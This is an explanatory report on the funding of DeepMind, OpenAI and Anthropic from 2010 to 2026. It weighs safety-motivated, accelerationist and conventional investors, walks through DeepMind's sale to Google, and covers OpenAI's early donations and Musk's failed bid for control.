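# Who funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: safety-motivated investors, accelerationist funds and the growing need for capital, 2010 to 2026

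## The two kinds of investor, and how to tell whether a lab chose between them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the best known, and between 2010 and 2026 they took money from people who disagreed deeply about AI. Some backers thought advanced AI might end in catastrophe and wanted careful people to build it, while others thought the real harm would come from building it too slowly. A much larger group wanted a return and expressed no view. It is fairly easy to find out who invested, but much harder to find out whether a lab wanted those investors for their beliefs or simply needed their money.

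### The labs and their bills

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and later merged it with its own research group, Google Brain.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, puts OpenAI's stock market listing in 2027.

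Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

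All three needed outside money because a lab pays for chips and researchers before it has a model to sell. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The estimate spreads the price of the hardware over its working life and counts only each run's share, so a lab that buys its own chips needs far more cash at the start. If costs kept growing at that rate, the largest runs would each cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and only the best-funded organizations could pay for them.

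The final training run is also a small part of a lab's spending. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its expenses at $9.7 billion, made up of $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for running the models and $2.9 billion for staff. Anthropic had to cover the gap with money from investors or by paying staff partly in shares.

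In 2026 the reason for raising money changed. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and for the first time its operations brought in more cash than they used (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it lists.) But the company's plans had outgrown its sales. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The same source puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counted $141 billion raised, $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according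 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### What an investor gets for the money

The founders of Alder, an invented company, own all 8 million of its shares and need $2 million. The company creates 2 million new shares and sells them to an investor at $1 each. A sale of new shares like this is called a funding round. Rounds are lettered in order, so this one is Alder's Series A. Alder now has 10 million shares, so at the price the investor paid, the company is worth $10 million, including the new cash. This is called its post-money valuation.

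A year later Alder sells 2.5 million new shares, at $4 each, to a growth fund. This Series B brings in $10 million at a post-money valuation of $50 million. The founders have sold nothing, but their stake falls from 80% to 64% because there are now more shares. This is called dilution. It doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. The Series A investor's stake falls from 20% to 16%, but its value rises from $2 million to $8 million. Each round that sells a fifth of the company multiplies every earlier holder's percentage by 0.8, so after five more such rounds the Series A investor would own about 5%. An early backer who hoped to steer a company by voting has to keep buying shares or get some other right in writing.

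Suppose the Series A investor now sells 500,000 shares to a pension fund for $2 million. In this secondary sale, the seller gets the money, Alder gets none, and the number of shares stays the same. A listing can combine both kinds of sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers new shares that the company sells and existing shares that their holders sell, with a warning that the company receives nothing from the holders' sales.

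Shares can also come without a vote. If Alder had made its Series B shares non-voting, the growth fund would own a fifth of the company and have no say in electing its directors.

| Holder (before the secondary sale) | Shares | Part of the company's value | Part of the votes if Series B shares carry none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 8 million | 64% | 80% |
| Series A investor | 2 million | 16% | 20% |
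| Series B investor | 2.5 million | 20% | 0% |

Anthropic's Class N stock is of this sort, and its holders are mainly companies that do business with Anthropic. The shares generally become ordinary voting shares if a holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the restriction depends on who owns them.

Alder might instead offer the growth fund a board observer seat, which would let the fund's representative attend board meetings but not vote. Observers hear what directors hear and can argue their case, which may give the fund more influence than a small block of votes would. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, held such a seat at the company.

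### Where the labels come from

A safety-motivated investor is someone who says they fund a lab mainly to lower the risk from advanced AI rather than for profit. The definition relies on what people say because nobody can observe a motive directly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who backed both DeepMind and Anthropic, accepts the description in substance. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he spoke of wanting to "displace money that doesn't care". Moskovitz also accepts it. In a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he says that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing". In early 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling it. Giving up billions of dollars is better evidence of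 motive than a quotation, although they made the transfer years after investing.

Many of these investors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its followers came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. But a person can fear AI without being interested in the movement, and many effective altruists spend their money on other causes. The movement's name has also become something of an accusation. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that some of Anthropic's newly rich staff are open effective altruists and that others are "hiding in plain sight". Nobody can check a suspicion like that, so statements on the record are a safer guide.

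An accelerationist holds that faster AI development is good in itself and that slowing it for safety does harm. The British writer Nick Land had earlier used the word in philosophy for the idea of intensifying capitalism until it transforms society. The Silicon Valley version, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", began with a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022, and its name is a play on effective altruism. Its supporters generally consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible and trust competition to deal with such dangers better than regulation would. Investors including Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up program Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Andreessen also set out similar views in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto of 2023. Supporters call their opponents "doomers"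 and "decels", insults that few of them would accept.

The accelerationist movement had no name until 2022, so no lab can have picked an investor in 2021 for belonging to it, though the investor may well have held the same views already. The label also fits people better than funds, because a venture firm invests mostly on behalf of clients such as pension schemes and university endowments, which may never have heard of e/acc. Disliking a particular AI law is not enough to make someone an accelerationist, since a person can think a rule badly written and still want developers to slow down when a model looks dangerous.

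Conventional investors are venture, growth, pension or sovereign funds that invest for return and state no position on how fast AI should develop. Hardly anyone claims this label or objects to it, because it only indicates the lack of a stated position. Strategic investors are companies that buy shares in a lab and also sell it chips or computing power, or sell its models to their own customers.

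Most of the money came from these last two groups. Shultz, citing Bloomberg, lists well-known venture firms and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's largest private investors. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places Amazon and Google among those the listing enriched most. Anthropic's Series A, the round most plausibly motivated by safety, raised $124 million, less than 0.1% of the $141 billion in Mowshowitz's count. Even that round had a mix of investors, as the EA Forum's entry on the company names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz.

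People have also changed position. Moskovitz donated to OpenAI, fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial, backed Anthropic, and by November 2026 was calling on Anthropic and all other frontier developers to slow down. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round while worrying that another lab would speed up the race, and in 2023 he told Semafor that his plan had failed. Musk helped to start OpenAI and signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. His company SpaceX now has a frontier lab and rents computing power to Anthropic. A lab's choice should be judged by what the investor was known to believe on the day of the deal.

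### Evidence that a lab chose a backer for its beliefs

The most direct evidence that a lab chose between the two kinds of investor is an offer it refused over values. This evidence is strongest when a document from the time gives both the terms and the reason. Founders who explain a refusal years later have had time to find a flattering reason, and the real one may have been the price, a legal worry or a personal dislike. Few such refusals become public, because private companies seldom publish the offers they turn down and investors do not like to advertise their rejections.

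A lab may also accept a worse price from the backer it prefers, as ordinary start-ups sometimes do. In *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, Hsu (2004) studied young companies with several offers in their first professional round and compared the bids each one received. Founders were three times more likely to accept an offer from a venture capitalist with a high reputation, and those investors got their shares at a discount of 10 to 14%. In one case from the study, retold by Knowledge at Wharton, a company turned down the highest bid, from a fund with nine earlier deals in its field, and accepted one that valued it at $12.5 million from a fund with 33 such deals.

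The founders in that story accepted a lower valuation to get experience and contacts, and nobody was acting on ideology. For Alder, a discount of that size would mean a valuation of about $7 million instead of $8 million before the new money. A lab that accepted a similar discount from a famous safety advocate might likewise have wanted introductions to researchers it hoped to hire. Only a discount well beyond the usual range, or one given to a backer with little else to offer, would suggest that the lab was acting on its beliefs. Even then, the valuation alone can mislead, because contracts also settle board seats and who gets paid first if the company fails, so the offer with the lower valuation is sometimes the better deal.

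Voting rights offer another way to compare investors. If a lab sells voting shares to one investor and non-voting shares to another, it presumably trusts them differently, but the reason may be commercial. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic for users, yet customers who buy through their cloud marketplaces account for almost half of its sales, according to Nolan's report on the S-1. Any company might hesitate to give voting rights to a rival it depends on. The comparison is more informative when the two investors are of the same sort and buy in the same round, and less informative when votes carry little power. Under the structure in Anthropic's S-1, the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors, so an outside shareholder gives up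 very little by having no vote.

Whether a lab chose its investor depends on what other money was available at the time. A lab with only one offer did not really choose, even if its views matched the investor's. The size of the round matters because a wealthy individual can lead a round of $124 million, while very few institutions can lead one of $10 billion. But a large round does not prove that the lab had few options. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to building more frontier computing, and a company in that position can be selective about its investors. The best evidence that a lab had a choice is rival written offers, or a round in which investors asked for more shares than the company was selling. Reports of such demand often come from the company or its bankers, who benefit when the company appears popular.

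### Praise from founders, and investors who do the choosing

When Anthropic announced its Series A in 2021, Dario Amodei said the company was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission". He may well have been sincere, but the statement is weak evidence that Anthropic chose between investors, because founders say this kind of thing about nearly every investor after the deal is done. Amodei could have used the same words whether Tallinn had beaten ten other bidders or been the only one.

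More simply, a lab can end up with backers who share its views because the backers pick the lab. Economists who study venture capital treat a deal as a match in which each side accepts or rejects the other. Anthropic said in the same announcement that it expected to concentrate on research in the near term, so many conventional funds that wanted sales soon may have stayed away without Anthropic refusing any of them. Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. Earlier, he had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with people there, but he put no money in. Semafor's account doesn't make clear whether OpenAI declined or Tallinn changed his mind, and it would count as a lab choosing only if OpenAI refused.

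## DeepMind's investors and its sale to Google, 2010 to 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started looking for money in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do, but had no product in mind that might repay an investor. Most investors saw the field as a dead end after half a century of disappointing results, and many scientists were doubtful too. One prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his plan was "just nonsense", according to *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a Blockworks newsletter issue that draws on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*.

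David Gammon, a private investor, would put money in only if the founders also pitched to his wife and three sons at his home. They did, and the family voted unanimously to invest. Hassabis later told Mallaby that he had not enjoyed pitching to a fourteen-year-old, but that he couldn't have got the company off the ground without Gammon.

### Peter Thiel and the first round

Hassabis approached Peter Thiel much more deliberately. Thiel had co-founded PayPal, invested early in Facebook and set up the venture firm Founders Fund. He was also one of the few people who took AGI seriously. In 2009 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the Singularity, the idea that machines will one day overtake human intelligence and transform the world. He sat on a panel next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of such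 machines. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel told the audience that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel the following year. Hassabis approached Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews. Hassabis had once been the world's second-best under-14 chess player, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. He said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting.

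Founders Fund invested £1.4 million (about $2.3 million) for nearly half of DeepMind, which valued the whole company at roughly $5 million. Thiel wanted the founders to move to Silicon Valley because he doubted that anyone could build a big technology company elsewhere. Hassabis persuaded him to let DeepMind stay in London.

DeepMind's founders sold half the company for $2.3 million. Mallaby writes that in 2010 "there was no other capital available", so the low price is better explained by the founders' weak position than by generosity to a favored investor.

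Hassabis did choose whom to pursue, though, and he needed investors who believed AGI was possible at all. In 2010 most people who believed this knew one another through Yudkowsky's writing or the summits, so a founder raising money among them was bound to meet both people who expected AGI to rescue humanity and people who expected it to destroy humanity. DeepMind's founders took both possibilities seriously. They thought that understanding the risks made them the right people to build the technology, and Suleyman has said that their aim was never to stop or pause it, only to "mitigate the downsides".

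### Musk, Tallinn and the later rounds

Elon Musk met Hassabis about two years after the first funding round, at a conference organized by Founders Fund, which had invested in both DeepMind and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. They later had lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria, where Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk had not considered this, and he soon bought shares in DeepMind. Metz and colleagues write that he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology, and that the investment broke an informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

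Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, was already worried about AI when he invested in DeepMind. He told the physicist Steve Hsu in a 2026 podcast that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, met Yudkowsky in 2009 and has known Hassabis since about 2011. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead traced Tallinn's concern to his experience as a DeepMind shareholder. Tallinn's fund skipped DeepMind's first round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

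*LLM History Series*, a set of online slides by Lynskey, is a weaker source that lists two other backers: Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, and Scott Banister, an American technology investor. Nothing in the slides suggests that either had views about how fast AI should develop. By this report's definitions, Horizons looks like a conventional investor.

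Thiel's views are harder to determine. In 2009 he spoke about saving the world and shared a platform with Yudkowsky, so he had certainly heard the case for worrying. But Discover summarized his talk at that year's summit as an argument that economic forecasts depend on expected technological progress, and anyone who believes that has good reason to want technology to move quickly. Founders Fund's later stake in OpenAI is weak evidence of what he believed in 2010. Still, he clearly talked mainly about the promise of the technology, while two other DeepMind shareholders talked mainly about the danger.

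### Who owned DeepMind at the sale

British companies have to file lists of their shareholders. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reported the holdings from DeepMind's annual return at the time of the sale in January 2014. The last two columns of the table divide the lowest and highest reported prices equally among the shares, leaving out any stock options or special rights, so they are only a rough guide to what each holder received.

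| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $400 million | Value at $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $109 million | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $84 million | $136 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $21 million | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $18 million | $29 million |
| Elon Musk, through a trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $12 million | $20 million |
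| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| All others, including Tallinn | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $155 million | $252 million |

Founders Fund held more shares than any one founder but fewer than the three founders together, who had 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%. Pulse reported that the fund owned more than all three combined, but its own figures contradict this. Dilution had cut the fund's stake from nearly half to just over a quarter.

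Nobody held a majority of the shares, so it mattered who controlled the board, which could hire and dismiss the chief executive and negotiate with possible buyers. Founders Fund had one director on the board, Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm and another co-founder of PayPal. According to a DeepMind spokesperson, the founders always held a majority of the seats.

These terms were fairly generous to founders who had sold almost half their company in a single round. Nosek's enthusiasm may be part of the reason. According to Shortform's *#870* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, Nosek championed the investment and flew to London for board meetings when most people thought AI was hopeless. Thiel let his partners act on such convictions.

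The board seat is weak evidence of whose beliefs the founders preferred, because an investor who buys nearly half a company normally expects one. Musk and Tallinn also invested later and took much smaller stakes.

### Why the founders decided to sell

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent. He believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Two events in 2012 and 2013 changed his mind.

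The first was an auction. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students published a system that recognized everyday objects in pictures with surprising accuracy. They then invited companies to bid for the three of them. DeepMind dropped out early, leaving Google, Microsoft and the Chinese internet company Baidu. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. Google therefore paid about nineteen times as much for three researchers as Founders Fund had paid for nearly half of DeepMind.

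By 2013, DeepMind's researchers were teaching a program to play old Atari games such as Pong and Space Invaders. They gave it only the pixels on the screen and the score, not the rules. This was a real test of machine learning, and it also helped with fundraising because many investors had grown up with the games. Hassabis hoped to raise $65 million in a third round, but when the round was nearly complete, Founders Fund went back on a promise to invest $10 million. Hassabis found another investor at the last moment, but the company came close to missing payroll. He told Mallaby that the experience was "deeply scary".

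After that scare, Hassabis went back to an email from Alan Eustace, a Google executive. Eustace had written that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, had named Hassabis as someone doing revolutionary work. Page later told Hassabis that he could spend his career trying to build a company like Google, or he could join Google and use its resources to build AGI. Hassabis thought this was "a pretty good argument". By then he was tired of investors and wanted computers.

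### Google's offer and Facebook's

Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. Metz and colleagues date both companies' interest to the end of 2012, while Lynskey places Facebook's attempt in late 2013. The founders set two conditions for any buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI work. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not agree to the conditions. Google accepted them, and the founders sold to Google.

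The sale to Google is the best evidence that DeepMind ever chose a funder on principle. DeepMind turned down a rival bidder that had more to offer the founders personally, and its stated reason concerned the dangers of the technology.

The account is open to some doubt because it appeared almost ten years after the sale and Hassabis and Suleyman both spoke to the newspaper. Google also had other attractions, including its computers and the researchers it had just hired from Toronto. A bigger payout to the founders need not have meant a higher price for the whole company, so the other shareholders may have lost nothing by the choice. It is safe to say only that the conditions mattered to the founders and that Facebook's refusal counted against it, since they might have preferred Google even if Facebook had accepted them.

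The founders also gave more weight to a set of promises than to whether the buyer shared their worries about AI risk. Page was one of the least worried people in the industry. Metz and colleagues describe a party at which he told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favoring his own kind.

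Reports of the price vary. AIChief, which republished an article from The Verge, gives a range of $400 million to $650 million. Fortune (2023) gives $500 million, Pulse about $600 million, and both the New York Times history and Mallaby's book $650 million. Mallaby writes that Hassabis made $136 million, which is about what the 20.9% stake listed for him in the share register would have been worth at $650 million. This supports the $650 million price, unless Mallaby calculated Hassabis's gain from the same filing.

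The promised ethics board first met on August 14, 2015, about nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Page both attended. By the end of that year, Musk had helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google. Google had bought all of DeepMind, so no outside investor was left who could insist that it keep its promise about the board.

### What the worried shareholders could do

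Musk tried to stop the sale. According to Fortune's summary of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, he went to Hassabis in 2013 and said, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Business Insider, relying on the same book, reports that Musk also tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind himself, with Luke Nosek's help. Isaacson dates Musk's quarrel with Page to a birthday party in 2013, shortly before he approached Hassabis, but the New York Times places it at a party in July 2015, after the sale. The order of events is therefore uncertain, though Musk's fear is the same in both accounts.

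Nosek, Musk's partner in the plan, was Founders Fund's representative on DeepMind's board. If they had succeeded, DeepMind would have had an owner who was openly afraid of AI. But they were still looking for money while Google had plenty. Hassabis had just been through a funding round in which a promised $10 million failed to arrive, so he had good reason to prefer a buyer who could certainly pay. Choosing Google doesn't show that he cared less about safety than Musk did.

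Musk and Tallinn had about 4% of the voting shares between them, too few to force a shareholders' meeting or stop a sale. Under the UK's Companies Act, investors need 5% of the voting shares to make the directors call a meeting, and more than 25% of the votes cast to block a change to the company's rules.

A small shareholder's refusal to sell seldom achieves much. Start-up investors usually sign a "drag-along" clause, which lets an agreed majority make everyone else sell on the same terms. Even without one, British law lets a buyer force out the remaining shareholders once holders of 90% of the shares accept its offer. Tallinn's 1% was worth between $4 million and $6.5 million at the reported prices. It gave him a reason to stay in touch with Hassabis and perhaps some influence in conversation, but no way to set conditions.

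Founders Fund was the only outside investor with real power. Its 27% stake was enough to block a change to the company's rules, and together with Musk and Tallinn it held slightly more of the company than the three founders did. It was also managing other people's money and stood to receive well over $100 million from the sale. Anyone hoping to prevent the sale to Google by buying shares would have needed a stake that large and a willingness to give up the profit.

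### The attempts to leave Google

Under Google, DeepMind could spend far more than its earlier investors could have supported. It grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500 within a few years and lost £54.3 million in 2015, mostly because of staff costs. Those costs soon reached $260 million a year. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Google spent nearly $10 billion over ten years on DeepMind's research in London.

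Hassabis and Suleyman nevertheless tried to make DeepMind independent again. They recruited Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who pledged $1 billion to help. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to release the company, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which cites Mallaby's book. The talks had failed by 2021.

Hoffman's $1 billion pledge is the clearest sign that the founders still wanted a different backer after the sale. It was more than 400 times what Founders Fund had paid in 2010, so money for AGI was no longer so hard to find. But it would have covered less than four years of salaries at $260 million a year, with nothing left for computers. Google was spending an average of almost $1 billion a year on DeepMind, according to Mallaby's figures. An independent DeepMind would soon have had to raise money again,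 probably from investors who cared more about returns than Hoffman did.

The founders also had very little bargaining power. In 2013 they had controlled the board and could play two bidders against each other. After the sale Google owned every share, and no outside offer could succeed without its agreement. Hoffman's views on AI did not affect the result.

By 2026 the failure looked less damaging. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money from things like advertising. OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion that year, was already testing ads.

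## OpenAI moves from donations to capped-profit shares, 2015 to 2020

In May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about AI. Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing it, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a lab whose work would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk, who had failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind, thought the idea was worth discussing.

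*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, which became public through a lawsuit Musk brought in 2024. The founders wrote them to each other while they were still making up their minds, so the emails are better evidence than most of what founders tell reporters years later. But each side had reason to release the messages that helped its case, and the founders settled a good deal by phone or in person.

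### A billion-dollar pledge

In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. Altman didn't explain his choices, but Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were all giving away large fortunes, so he may have wanted them as donors as much as trustees. None of the three was among the donors OpenAI named when it launched that December.

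Altman and Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

According to OpenAI's announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, the individual donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator. The organizations were Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm. Together, these donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

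The donors gave far less than they had pledged. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. The total was therefore roughly $130 million, or about 13% of the pledge.

The pledge helped OpenAI hire even before anyone paid it. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top researchers. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers for everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding employees' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Even then, ten researchers cost less than $3 million a year, so the lab did not yet need a billion dollars.

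Musk was the donor most openly worried about AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015), he had already committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to keep AI from harming humanity. Most of the other donors came from his and Altman's circles. Livingston and YC Research belonged to Y Combinator, where Thiel was a part-time partner, and Thiel had co-founded PayPal with Musk. Amazon Web Services had a commercial reason to build ties with an AI lab, since it rents out computing power. Nothing in the emails suggests that Altman turned anyone away because of their views about AI.

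### Open Philanthropy's grant and its board seat

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He later said the seat was meant to let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. The grant gave Moskovitz, through Karnofsky, some of the influence that Altman had once considered giving him directly. Jaan Tallinn also offered to fund safety research at OpenAI, but nothing came of it.

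The grant puzzled some people who worried about AI. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else, an endorsement from people who cared about safety.

The argument was reasonable when OpenAI appeared to have a billion dollars. But $30 million turned out to be almost a quarter of everything the nonprofit received from donors, so the money mattered a great deal. OpenAI may also have valued the endorsement.

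By one later account, Altman invited Open Philanthropy to take part but would not have minded if it had declined to make the grant. If so, OpenAI wanted Karnofsky on the board and was not selling the seat to pay its bills. This is the best evidence that OpenAI welcomed a donor partly for his concern about safety. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI preferred such donors to others, because no one with different views is known to have offered $30 million for a seat and been refused.

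Critics of the grant think it helped a company that made AI more dangerous. Karnofsky has acknowledged that some people believe OpenAI did more harm than good by speeding up AI, and he agrees that faster progress, all else equal, leaves less time to prepare. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, so the grant should be judged by what Karnofsky achieved on the board. He reportedly pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. But he was one of eight directors by 2019, and nobody can know what the other seven would have done without him.

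### How much the founders thought they needed

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's researchers were training a program to play Dota 2, a complicated online battle game, and found that it improved as they gave it more computers. On July 12 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk and Brockman that the lab needed to go from 600 GPUs (the graphics chips used to train AI models) to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the GPUs would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year, which Open Philanthropy's grant alone would have covered.

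Sutskever also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially from there. He thought someone could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, an upper limit about 75 times what OpenAI's donors gave in total.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI work at Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. That was nearly twice the total OpenAI would ever raise in donations.

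### Musk's terms and the founders' refusal

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The next month OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. They then spent about six weeks negotiating over who would control a new for-profit company.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. In mid-September he emailed Sutskever his plan for the board. The Series A investors would appoint four directors, and Musk would hold a large majority of the Series A shares. Ordinary shareholders would elect three more, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. On a board of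 sixteen, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the least he would be comfortable with.

Under Musk's plan, a new director could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk would have four appointees on a board of seven, and any two directors could block a new one. If his appointees stayed loyal, he would keep his majority until he chose to give it up.

Musk was serious enough about the plan to have his wealth manager register a company, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

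Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. Although Musk had told them he did not want to control AGI, the negotiations had convinced them that absolute control was very important to him. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and for the same reason they opposed a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

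Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be providing "free funding for you to create a startup". OpenAI later wrote that Musk withheld funding during the talks and that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations.

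The September 20 email is strong evidence that the founders refused money on principle. They were turning down Musk, one of their biggest donors, and they set out his terms and their objection at the time. They didn't trust one man with so much power, but they did not object to his views on AI. Musk was probably the most worried about AI of OpenAI's original donors, and Brockman and Sutskever shared his worry.

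The founders also had personal interests at stake. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They told Altman they could not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Altman got the title in 2019, but Musk would have held it under his own plan.

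### Other ways to pay

After the talks failed, the founders looked for money elsewhere. The table lists the main options in the emails and in a timeline that OpenAI published in December 2024.

| Option | What it might bring | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More donations | Tens of millions of dollars (Altman) or hundreds of millions (Brockman and Sutskever) | Far less than the hardware would eventually cost |
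| A larger gift from Karnofsky | Perhaps $100 million | He had made no firm promise and wanted OpenAI to stay a nonprofit |
| A public sale of digital tokens | Cash in advance for computing | Some safety staff feared unintended effects, and Musk feared a loss of credibility |
| Joining Tesla | A budget of $1 billion at once, and more later | OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla |
| Shares with a limited return | Money from Hoffman and from four or five large companies | Investors had to accept the limit |

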